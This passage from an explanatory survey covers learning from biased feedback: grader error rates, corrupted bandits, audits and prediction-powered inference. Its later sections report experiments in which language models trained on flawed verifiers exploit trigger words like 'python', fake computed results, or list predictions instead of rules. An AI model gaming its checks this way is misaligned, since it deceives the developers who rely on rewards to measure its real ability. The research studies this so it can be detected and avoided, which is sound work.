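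A grader's accuracy is a poor substitute for J. Suppose 90 percent of answers are wrong, and a grader passes 5 percent of the wrong answers and 3 percent of the correct ones. About 86 percent of its verdicts are right, but its J is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so it would slowly push a learner in the wrong direction.

A misleading grader is still useful to someone who knows its error rates, because dividing by a negative J corrects the reversed ranking. When J = 0, the correct ranking can't be recovered from the grader's feedback.

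### Why the error rates are usually unknown

The correction depends on accurate error rates, which a learner cannot infer from the average reward, just as the flip rate could not be inferred from recorded approvals. If the learner assumes rates of 5 and 10 percent when the true rates are 10 and 20, it corrects the observed 59 percent to 64 percent instead of 70.

A learner can measure the rates directly by running the grader on answers already known to be correct or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that, for a J of 0.7, about 1,800 correct and 1,800 wrong answers are enough to put the estimate within 10 percent of its true value with 95 percent confidence. A J of 0.2 requires about 22,000 of each. A learner with no such answers can compare several raters, if their errors are independent, or look for anchor points.

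The search for anchor points relies on estimated label probabilities. *Dual T* (2020) shows that when data are limited, these estimates are much less accurate for noisy labels than for clean ones, because a flexible program starts to fit the random flips. Small mistakes in the error rates can matter. In a five-class example from *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, changing two entries in the table of rates, by 2 percent of the table's total, changed the most probable class.

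Knowing the average error rates exactly is not enough if errors depend on the case. Suppose the grader fails 20 percent of correct answers of any length, but passes 20 percent of wrong answers that are long and none that are short. Half the wrong answers in the calibration set are long, so the learner measures ρ⁺ as 10 percent. It then compares a method that writes long answers, 50 percent of them correct, with one that writes short answers, 55 percent of them correct. The grader passes 50 percent of the long answers and 44 percent of the short ones. The learner corrects these figures to 57 and 49 percent, so the worse method still scores higher. If the learner then writes more long answers, the true ρ⁺ rises toward 20 percent and the measured rate is out of date.

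Gupta and Joshi describe a case of this from language-model training. When the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, a related correction failed even though it used the true error rates.

### A limit on total corruption

Some learners can work without knowing the error rates if the total corruption is small. The standard setting is the *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. In 2018, Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme added an adversary that can alter the rewards. They measured its total corruption, C, by taking the largest change it makes to any option's reward in each round and adding these up over all rounds.

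If the learner knows C, it can allow for the worst. After n tries of an option, corruption can have moved its average reward by at most C/n. Chance moves the average by about √(log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds. The learner adds both margins to each option's average and chooses the option with the highest total. An option whose true reward is lower than the best by Δ stops looking attractive once both margins are small compared with Δ, which takes on the order of

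log T / Δ² + C / Δ

tries. Each of these tries costs Δ, so the total loss from that option is of order

log T / Δ + C

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning with noisy rewards, and the second is the loss added by corruption. Over a million rounds with Δ = 0.1, the first term is about 138. If the adversary flips 1,000 rewards between 0 and 1, it adds a loss of order 1,000, or about 0.001 per round. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme's algorithm works without being given C, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

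No learner can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C. Suppose there are two options, and the adversary lowers the better one's reward by Δ in every round, so that they look the same. Its budget of C lasts for C/Δ rounds. The learner cannot tell which option is better during those rounds, so it must lose at least C/2 either when the first option is better or when the second is.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if C is much smaller than the number of rounds. A small bias that never stops will eventually push C past any fixed limit. If the worse option's reward is always 0.15 too high, C reaches 150,000 over a million rounds. The guarantee then holds even if the learner chooses the worse option every time, for a total loss of 100,000.

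## What chosen tests and trusted checks can reveal

A bandit learner sees rewards only for the options it chooses, so its choices can hide a bias permanently. Suppose a shop orders from one of two suppliers each day. An adviser forecasts that supplier A will deliver 60 percent of orders on time and supplier B 50 percent. The forecast for A is right, but B would actually deliver 70 percent on time. The shop follows the advice and always orders from A. After 10,000 orders, about 6,000 have arrived on time, as forecast. The shop now has strong evidence that the adviser is right about A but no evidence about B, and it has received about 1,000 fewer on-time deliveries than B would have provided.

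Economists call a choice like this *self-confirming*. It is the best choice given the learner's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything the learner sees while it sticks with that choice. The learner's beliefs about the other options can still be wrong. For example, a central bank that holds to one inflation policy can learn how inflation and unemployment move together under that policy, but not how unemployment would respond to a different one.

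Suppose the shop thinks that B's rate is either 50 or 70 percent. If it cares only about the next order, it will try B only if it thinks 70 percent is more likely. A more patient shop would test B for a while, because it could use what it learned for years, but it might stop too early. Even if B's rate is 70 percent, there is a 15 percent chance that five or fewer of its first ten deliveries arrive on time. That would seem to confirm the forecast, and if the shop then went back to A for good, it would be making a permanent mistake because of a short run of bad luck.

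The shop can avoid this by ordering from B on a random 1 percent of days, regardless of how the early trials turn out. Over 10,000 orders, that gives about 100 trials. If the adviser is right, about ten fewer deliveries will be punctual as a result. If B's true rate is 70 percent, the result will typically be about four standard errors above the forecast, which exposes the adviser's bias.

### Checking one state from another

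Trying B works because the shop can see whether a delivery is late. The household robot cannot check its reward this way, because every time it tries the shower, it reads the reward from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues call states like the shower self-observing, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state.

They propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent receives reports about states other than the one it is in. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, for example. They prove that the agent can recover the true reward of every state, in a finite expected number of steps, under these conditions:

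- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- Whether a report is corrupt depends on where the agent receives it. A sound state gives only correct reports, whichever state they describe, though it may give no report about some states.
- At most q states are corrupt, and any states designated as safe are certain to be sound.
- For every state, the agent can receive reports about its reward either in at least one safe state or in more than 2q different states.

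One report from a safe state is enough to settle the answer. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote. Suppose at most two rooms in a house are corrupt, and the robot can ask about the shower from five rooms. If it hears "1" in the shower and the garage and "0" in the kitchen, hall and bedroom, the answer must be 0, because three rooms cannot all be corrupt. With only four rooms, the vote could be tied. If the reports all agree, three rooms are enough, because at least one of them must not be corrupt.

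Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the last condition. The agent can observe each reward from only one state, and one is more than 2q only if q is zero. So unless every state is safe, the theorem applies only if there is no corruption. Under decoupled feedback, average regret falls to zero for the Bayesian agent that could lose 0.9 per step in the earlier worst case.

The three moderators erred independently, but the corrupt states may all give the same false report, provided there are no more than q of them. The agent has to get this limit from a source other than the reports. Without it, the no-free-lunch problem returns, because a house in which every room gives the same wrong answer looks exactly like one with no corruption.

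Some kinds of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can receive careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory, and that stories about human life describe many states and can be accessed from many states. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because it mostly informs the agent about states near the current one. In their example, all the evidence about which of two states a person prefers comes from a state where the agent misreads the person's actions. The agent can't distinguish the misreading from a real preference, so it settles in the wrong state.

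### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that cannot get reports from elsewhere can still limit the damage by *quantilising*, which means picking at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose that one of 1,000 states is corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that rewards are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.968, about 32 states qualify. The agent has about a 3 percent chance of picking the corrupt one, and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per step. Its expected reward is therefore at least about 0.94, and its regret at most about 0.06. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward could end up in the corrupt state and earn nothing.

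In general, with q corrupt states out of S, Everitt and colleagues prove that the best threshold is 1 − √(q/S) and that the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that look best. If corruption were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would not help. The kind of randomness also matters, because an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one still spends most of its time in the corrupt state. If many actions lead to that state, most of its random actions will too.

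Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 each. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs of a million steps. The quantilising agent used a low threshold of 0.2.

| Goal tiles | Standard agent, observed | Standard agent, true | Quantilising agent, observed | Quantilising agent, true |
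|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

With two or four goal tiles, the agents' observed rewards are almost the same, so they can't be used to tell which agent was doing well. The quantilising agent's results also vary widely from run to run, because it cannot distinguish the corrupt tile from the others and sometimes picks it. Quantilising, like taking a median, limits the harm from bad feedback but doesn't identify which feedback is bad.

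### Random audits

The most direct way to measure a bias is to compare some of the feedback with a *trusted check*, an observation known to be correct or at least unbiased. Suppose a program grades 100,000 answers and passes 70 percent of them. An expert re-marks 200 answers chosen at random and finds that the program passed 24 wrong answers and failed 8 correct ones. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the program's marks are too high by an average of (24 − 8)/200 = 0.08. Subtracting this gap gives the corrected estimate:

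corrected average = average of all the feedback − average gap in the audit

or 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. The gaps in individual answers are 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the standard error of their average is 0.4/√200 = 0.028. The 95 percent interval for the bias runs from about 0.025 to 0.135. The interval for the true share of correct answers is about as wide, from 56.5 to 67.5 percent, because the average of 100,000 marks adds almost no noise of its own.

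The audit works because the gap includes the bias, so more audits make the estimate of that bias more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the corrected average is unbiased for any number of audits. The method, called prediction-powered inference, makes no assumption about how the program's errors arise. The errors may depend on the case, and a program that grades poorly makes the result less precise without biasing it.

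The number of audits needed to detect a gap of Δ follows from the standard formula that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, take as their starting point:

n = σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80 percent. For σ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.08, n is about 196. Detecting a gap half as large takes about 784 audits. Comparing two methods of answering also takes more audits, because the program may favor one. Detecting a difference of 0.08 between their gaps takes about 392 audits of each method.

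Subtracting the whole gap is not always the best use of an audit. The learner can instead start from the expert's marks and give the program's marks a weight λ:

average check + λ × (average of all the feedback − average feedback in the audit)

Setting λ = 1 is the same as subtracting the gap, and setting λ = 0 ignores the program. Chen, Guo and Li show that with the best λ and plenty of feedback, the number of audits needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the feedback and the truth. In the example, that fraction is 0.43, so the learner needs 43 percent fewer audits than it would without the program.

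| Use of the 200 audits | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average the expert's marks and ignore the program | 3.4 |
| Subtract the average gap | 2.8 |
| Weight the program's marks by 0.7, the best value here | 2.6 |
| Estimate the program's two error rates and correct for them | 3.9 |

The last row shows the correction from the previous section, which divides by Youden's J. It is less precise here than using no program, because the learner has to estimate each error rate from only part of the audit and then divide by 0.62. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, subtracting the gap always gives a lower variance. But the error rates can be more useful later, because if the next batch of answers is much better or worse, the average gap will change even if the two error rates do not.

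The audited answers have to be a random sample, and the program must not have trained on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that a program's errors look too small on its own training data, which makes the intervals too narrow. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a sample that was not random. One of its researchers re-marked the first tenth of each file to check a language-model judge. In one file, five of the seven true positives were in the first 22 rows, which would have had a probability of only 0.005 if the rows had been in random order. The judge's agreement with the researcher on those rows therefore does not show how well it did on the rest.

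### Auditing only the disagreements

Experts are expensive, but sending them only the cases on which cheaper sources disagree leaves the mistakes those sources share undetected. The two review-site moderators agree on 740 of 1,000 reviews. If they judge detailed reviews to be genuine and vague ones to be fake, as in the earlier example, both are wrong about 195 of those 740. An expert who examines all 260 disagreements will find one mistake in each but none of the 195 shared ones. If the moderators' errors were independent, they would share only about 20 mistakes. An expert could tell the two situations apart by checking 50 of the agreed reviews at random, which would turn up about 13 mistakes if the moderators judge by detail and one or two if their errors are independent.

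*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) measured the problem in company annual reports. Four language-model systems searched the reports for financial thresholds that lenders impose on borrowers, and other models then read a sample of 420 reports in full. The readers found a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four systems had flagged one. Where all four had found nothing, about 5 percent of reports contained a threshold, or about 1 percent under a narrower definition. An audit that checked only disagreements would have missed all of these. None of the 16 shared misses in the sample came from the systems overlooking a clause in the text they were given.

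Medical researchers have made the same mistake when evaluating diagnostic tests. They compared a new test with an older, imperfect one and used a third test only on patients whose two results differed. Suppose the results agree for 90 percent of patients. A third test no better than a coin toss will still match the new test in about half of the remaining cases, raising the new test's apparent accuracy from 90 to 95 percent. Further testing can only raise the figure, because nobody retests the patients whose results agreed, even though both tests may be wrong. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, finds that experts typically advise against the practice because its estimates are biased. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* discusses it in an appendix.

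An auditor can still concentrate on disagreements, as long as every agreed case has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. Suppose the expert examines each disagreement with probability 1/2 and each agreed review with probability 1/10. Each examined disagreement counts as two reviews, and each examined agreement counts as ten. The expert would examine about 204 reviews and find about 19 or 20 of the moderators' shared mistakes. Counting each of those mistakes ten times gives the correct estimate of about 195.

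Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, build a full method on this principle. A program labels every item, ordinary human coders label a random sample, and an expert decides some of the sampled cases. For each item in the sample, a statistical model uses the program's and coders' labels to predict the expert's decision. The method then calculates

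prediction + (V/ρ) × (expert's label − prediction)

where V is 1 if the expert examined the item and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the known chance of an examination. Since V/ρ averages 1, the prediction cancels out on average and leaves the expert's label. A second step of the same form extends the result from the sample to all the items. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, and the coders may be biased and make the same mistakes.

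Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items, with coders labelling 10 percent of them and experts examining between a tenth and a quarter of those. They estimated how strongly one feature predicts the true label, a coefficient whose true value was 1. Estimates from the program's labels, one coder's labels or a correction based on the coders' majority vote were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of their 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 1,000 runs. The majority vote failed because the coders tended to misjudge the same hard items. The new method's intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Its typical error was 10 to 17 percent smaller than with the experts' labels but not the coders', except in the hardest setting, where the coders' labels added almost nothing.

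The same simulations show that a small average bias can hide a large error in a coefficient. The majority-vote correction was off by less than one percentage point when estimating the overall share of positive items, because the coders' errors almost cancelled in that average. But the errors varied with the feature, so they badly distorted the coefficient.

### When the trusted check is biased

An audit measures the feedback's bias minus the check's bias. If the grading program's marks are 8 points too high and the expert's are 5 points too high, the audit finds a gap of 3 points, and the corrected average is still 5 points too high. If the program learned to grade from the same expert and reproduces the expert's bias exactly, the audit finds no gap. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this objection to human audits of language-model judges, arguing that if the human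 labels contain errors, an audit measures how well a judge agrees with the annotator rather than how often it is right.

Chew and Williams tested the harm this does by making the simulated expert wrong 7.5 percent of the time for items with a high value of the feature and 2.5 percent of the time for the rest. Although the error averaged only 5 percent, it reduced the share of intervals that contained the truth from about 94 percent to 78 percent. They therefore define their target as the label that the experts' procedure would assign. That is reasonable for questions of judgement, such as whether a comment is a personal attack, but it does not help a learner who needs an objective fact.

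Noise in the check is much less serious. If the expert's marks have an additional random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, the standard deviation of the gaps rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The audit then needs about 306 answers instead of 196, but it still finds the right gap.

If a check may itself be biased, a learner has several options, all of which need more outside knowledge. If the check's bias is known to be at most 2 points in either direction, the learner can widen its interval by 2 points at each end. If the human annotators' error rate is known, the learner can correct for it, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows, provided that the annotators' errors are independent of the judge's given the truth. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect measurements when no correct one is available, but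 shared errors are then a problem again. The objection is therefore right that an audit has to rely on something already trusted. The audit replaces the feedback's bias with the check's bias, which is an improvement if the check's bias is smaller.

### Learning in advance how advisers go wrong

When a learner can measure real outcomes, each measurement also tests the advice it received. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) trains a program to use these tests. The program has to find the best of up to 300 designs with only 30 measurements, while an adviser scores every design.

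Blumer and colleagues first trained the program on simulated problems with many kinds of flawed adviser. In one version, the adviser had access to different features of the designs than the program did, and this information might matter a lot or hardly at all. In another, it gave the relevant factors the wrong weights or used irrelevant ones. The simulation could then distort the scores further with noise, constant shifts, smooth biases, errors confined to some designs, or occasional false values. The program received no information about how reliable an adviser was. Training rewarded it for finding better designs, so it had to learn from the measurements how useful the scores were.

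One test was to find the wing shape with the highest ratio of lift to drag. A good adviser used a smaller version of the model that calculated the true ratio. A biased adviser reported lift alone, which favours shapes with too much drag. The table shows the total, over 30 steps, of the gap between the best design found so far and the best available. A total of zero is perfect, and 30 means no progress.

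| Method | Good adviser | Lift-only adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the adviser's ranking | 0.02 | 24.2 |
| Choose at random | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Program trained on advisers with wrong weights | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| The same, without the added distortions | 0.03 | 10.4 |
| Program trained on advisers who started from the true objective | 0.02 | 24.6 |

Following the lift-only adviser was worse than choosing at random. The program trained on a wide range of flawed advisers kept using the good adviser's scores but largely abandoned the biased adviser within a few measurements. A program trained on advisers who were too good did no better than trusting the adviser blindly. Methods that reduced their reliance on the adviser on a fixed schedule were in between, at about 8.

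The program's judgement depends on the prior over how advisers fail that it learns in training. When the advice varied smoothly but ranked the designs badly overall, a pattern the simulations seemed not to cover, methods that relied heavily on the scores moved towards poor designs. In a chemical reactor test where the adviser's scores became misleading near the best settings, the program coped better when trained on advisers with different information than when trained on advisers with wrong weights. Blumer and colleagues tested only problems with two or three visible features and advisers whose scores stayed fixed, so the results do not show how the program would handle an adviser who changes in response to its actions.

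## Experiments with language models trained on imperfect verifiers

When developers train a language model, its answers change in response to the feedback, and this can change how often the feedback is wrong.

Many developers train models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a *verifier* gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For a maths problem, the verifier usually compares the final number with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs the code on a set of tests. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the passing answers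 have an advantage of 1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, a verifier might pass each wrong answer with a probability of 20 percent. Such errors raise the average reward, so they are not noise in the sense used so far, but their rate stays the same throughout training. An error is *systematic* if its probability depends on the question or on something else about the answer. For example, a verifier might pass any answer that contains a certain word. The model can learn to use that word, so the error rate may rise from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

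Egashira and colleagues compared their effects by training two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could introduce errors into the verifier and still measure the models' true accuracy. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 further problems.

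| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
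| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up nearly as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. Random errors had this effect, as did the formatting rule, because the model could stop using the mark. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stalls well below the level reached with a perfect verifier. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost nothing. Delays and plateaus are not always easy to distinguish. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points below the perfect-verifier result at the end of training.

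The two trigger words had such different effects because the word a model was rewarded for also changed the rest of its answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up result, in one example −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

The models initially solved about a fifth of the problems, so an ordinary answer received a reward of about 0.2 on average, while an answer with the trigger word always received 1. The word therefore spread quickly, and once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer got the same reward and the models had little left to learn from. The rule that passed near misses also stopped the models' progress in this way, because almost all wrong answers were passing by about step 50.

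### Predicting the damage

To predict which triggers would cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated from the true rewards. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears only in the two correct answers has a conditional advantage of 1, and one that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

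They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

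Rewarding phrases that correlated with correct answers led to a plateau. When the rewarded phrases correlated with wrong answers, they caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

This is why a verifier's error rate before training can be a poor predictor of its error rate after training. Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to pass wrong answers that contain a trigger word. If 5 percent of wrong answers contain the word, Youden's J is 0.95, which is nearly perfect. If every answer contains the word after training, the verifier passes everything and J falls to 0.

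Training with a verifier that has a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier that passed near misses stricter, so that it accepted them on only one side of the true value. The stricter verifier passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to aim too high or too low, whereas accepting near misses on both sides still rewards answers centred on the true value.

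Triggers did less harm when they worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false pass 80 percent of the time instead of always, learning was much slower, but the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, they did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A model has to produce a trigger before it can learn to use it. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it.

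Wrongly failing correct answers was less harmful, even when a verifier failed every answer in English and almost every correct answer was initially in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both went on to improve. However, models can only work around the error if some correct answers can still pass. If a verifier fails every answer in a whole subject, the model gets no useful feedback on that subject.

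### Adding a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional trusted checks could repair the damage. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step turned most of a plateau into a delay. The "python" collapse still happened, though a little more slowly, but using the perfect verifier on every second step prevented it.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then passed every answer, which gave the models nothing to learn from, so nearly all further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. These trusted checks worked because they supplied a second source of rewards.

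The same three outcomes appeared in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But all these experiments used one arithmetic task and mostly one planted error at a time, and real verifiers may have several interacting faults.

### How much random error models tolerate

Rad and colleagues predicted from their analysis that the sign of J decides whether a model improves, and they tested this on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems and flipped the test programs' verdicts at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

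| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and lost almost all its ability when J was −0.1. This is good evidence for the predicted direction of learning. The 1,410 training steps were too few to test the further prediction that a positive J affects only the speed of learning, because the models trained with imperfect rewards were still behind when training ended.

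With J at 0.3, passing wrong programs harmed training more than failing correct ones. Rad and colleagues' formula, in which learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, suggests why. For a problem the model solves 12.8 percent of the time, the standard deviation is 0.19 if the verifier fails 70 percent of correct programs and 0.44 if it passes 70 percent of wrong ones. Learning should therefore start about 2.3 times as fast in the first case. Once few wrong answers remain, the formula predicts faster learning with a verifier that never fails a correct program, but these models were far from that stage.

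Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40 percent of the questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent. It reached 75.85 percent when all the rewards were correct. Training rewarded wrong answers and penalised correct ones on the reversed questions, but the correct rewards on the other 60 percent outweighed this.

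This tolerance depends on the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4. It also depends on how the errors are distributed. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards for up to 15 percent of whole groups of answers kept the best result within 2 points of normal, but reversing the rewards for 10 percent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

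### Improvement from random rewards

If rewards are completely random, J is 0 and a model should not improve. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

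Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations:

- Training limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. With random rewards, this limit may favour habits the model already has, including Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with maths.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a new set of problems that it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
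- Strong models may improve whatever the reward. Supporters of this view calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, and report gains in models other than Qwen.

These studies used different models, instructions and training settings, so the dispute remains open. Still, scores rose even when the rewards carried no information, which weakens the argument that a model's improvement after training shows its rewards were informative. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend comparing any result with that of training on random rewards, using more than one family of models, and testing on problems published after the model was made.

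### Answer keys made from a model's own mistakes

Shao and colleagues also reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys came within 5 percent of one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked these supposedly wrong keys, which came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct, because some problems had several valid answers and the checking program sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After a fuller check with language models and people, they removed 16.4 percent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

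The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these keys than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points on average when 10 percent were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box worked at least as well as training it on the wrong keys.

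These errors were especially easy to learn because the model already tended to give those answers. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high with the wrong keys as with the correct ones. It still scored slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but it solved fewer problems with several attempts. Training had made its answers more consistent without enabling it to solve more problems.

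Zhu and Kang then tried five training methods that might work better with unreliable rewards. With half the keys wrong, none beat the standard method by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard training on correct keys. One of the five was the correction mentioned earlier that failed despite using the true error rates.

People's mistakes were harmful too. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 62 percent of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

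Other experiments suggest that the model's existing abilities also matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the wrong answer each model gave most often in 96 attempts. Qwen models still did better on new problems even when almost all the answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well a model's abilities already match the task. A model can therefore tolerate bad feedback when it has little left to learn from it, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to teach it something new.

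### Incomplete tests for computer code

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted or selected the errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a popular collection of programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one set for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the standard for judging it in advance.

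The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On 292 new tasks, however, they scored only 0.20 points lower on the extra tests. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. The weak tests therefore inflated the training reward a good deal but had little effect on what the models learned.

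One reason is that no single trick exploited the errors on every task. On tasks with weak tests, the extra tests rejected nearly half of the passing programs, compared with about 2 percent on other tasks. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Correct programs for the same task also earned a reward of 1, so comparing answers usually did not favor wrong programs over correct ones. In 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the comparison favored only those programs. Even so, such programs did not become more common during training.

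Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and again found no growth in these errors. The errors did not grow in runs twice as long either, although for one of the models the test could easily have missed a moderate increase. The one sign of harm was that the first model scored 1.6 points lower on new tasks with weak tests after training on the original tests. Zhang found this only after looking at the data, and the effect went the other way in the second model, so it may be due to chance.

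The extra tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which the first model's program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that only about 48 percent of the programs were definitely wrong. In many of the other cases, the extra tests had rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs.

These results come from short programming tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Naturally occurring errors can do more harm when they reward a method that works across many questions. Gupta and Joshi cite logic problems in which models were supposed to find a general rule, but the verifier checked only their predictions for particular examples. The models learned to list predictions instead of finding rules, and the verifier's rewards diverged from the true rewards starting at about step 250.

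### The majority answer as a reward

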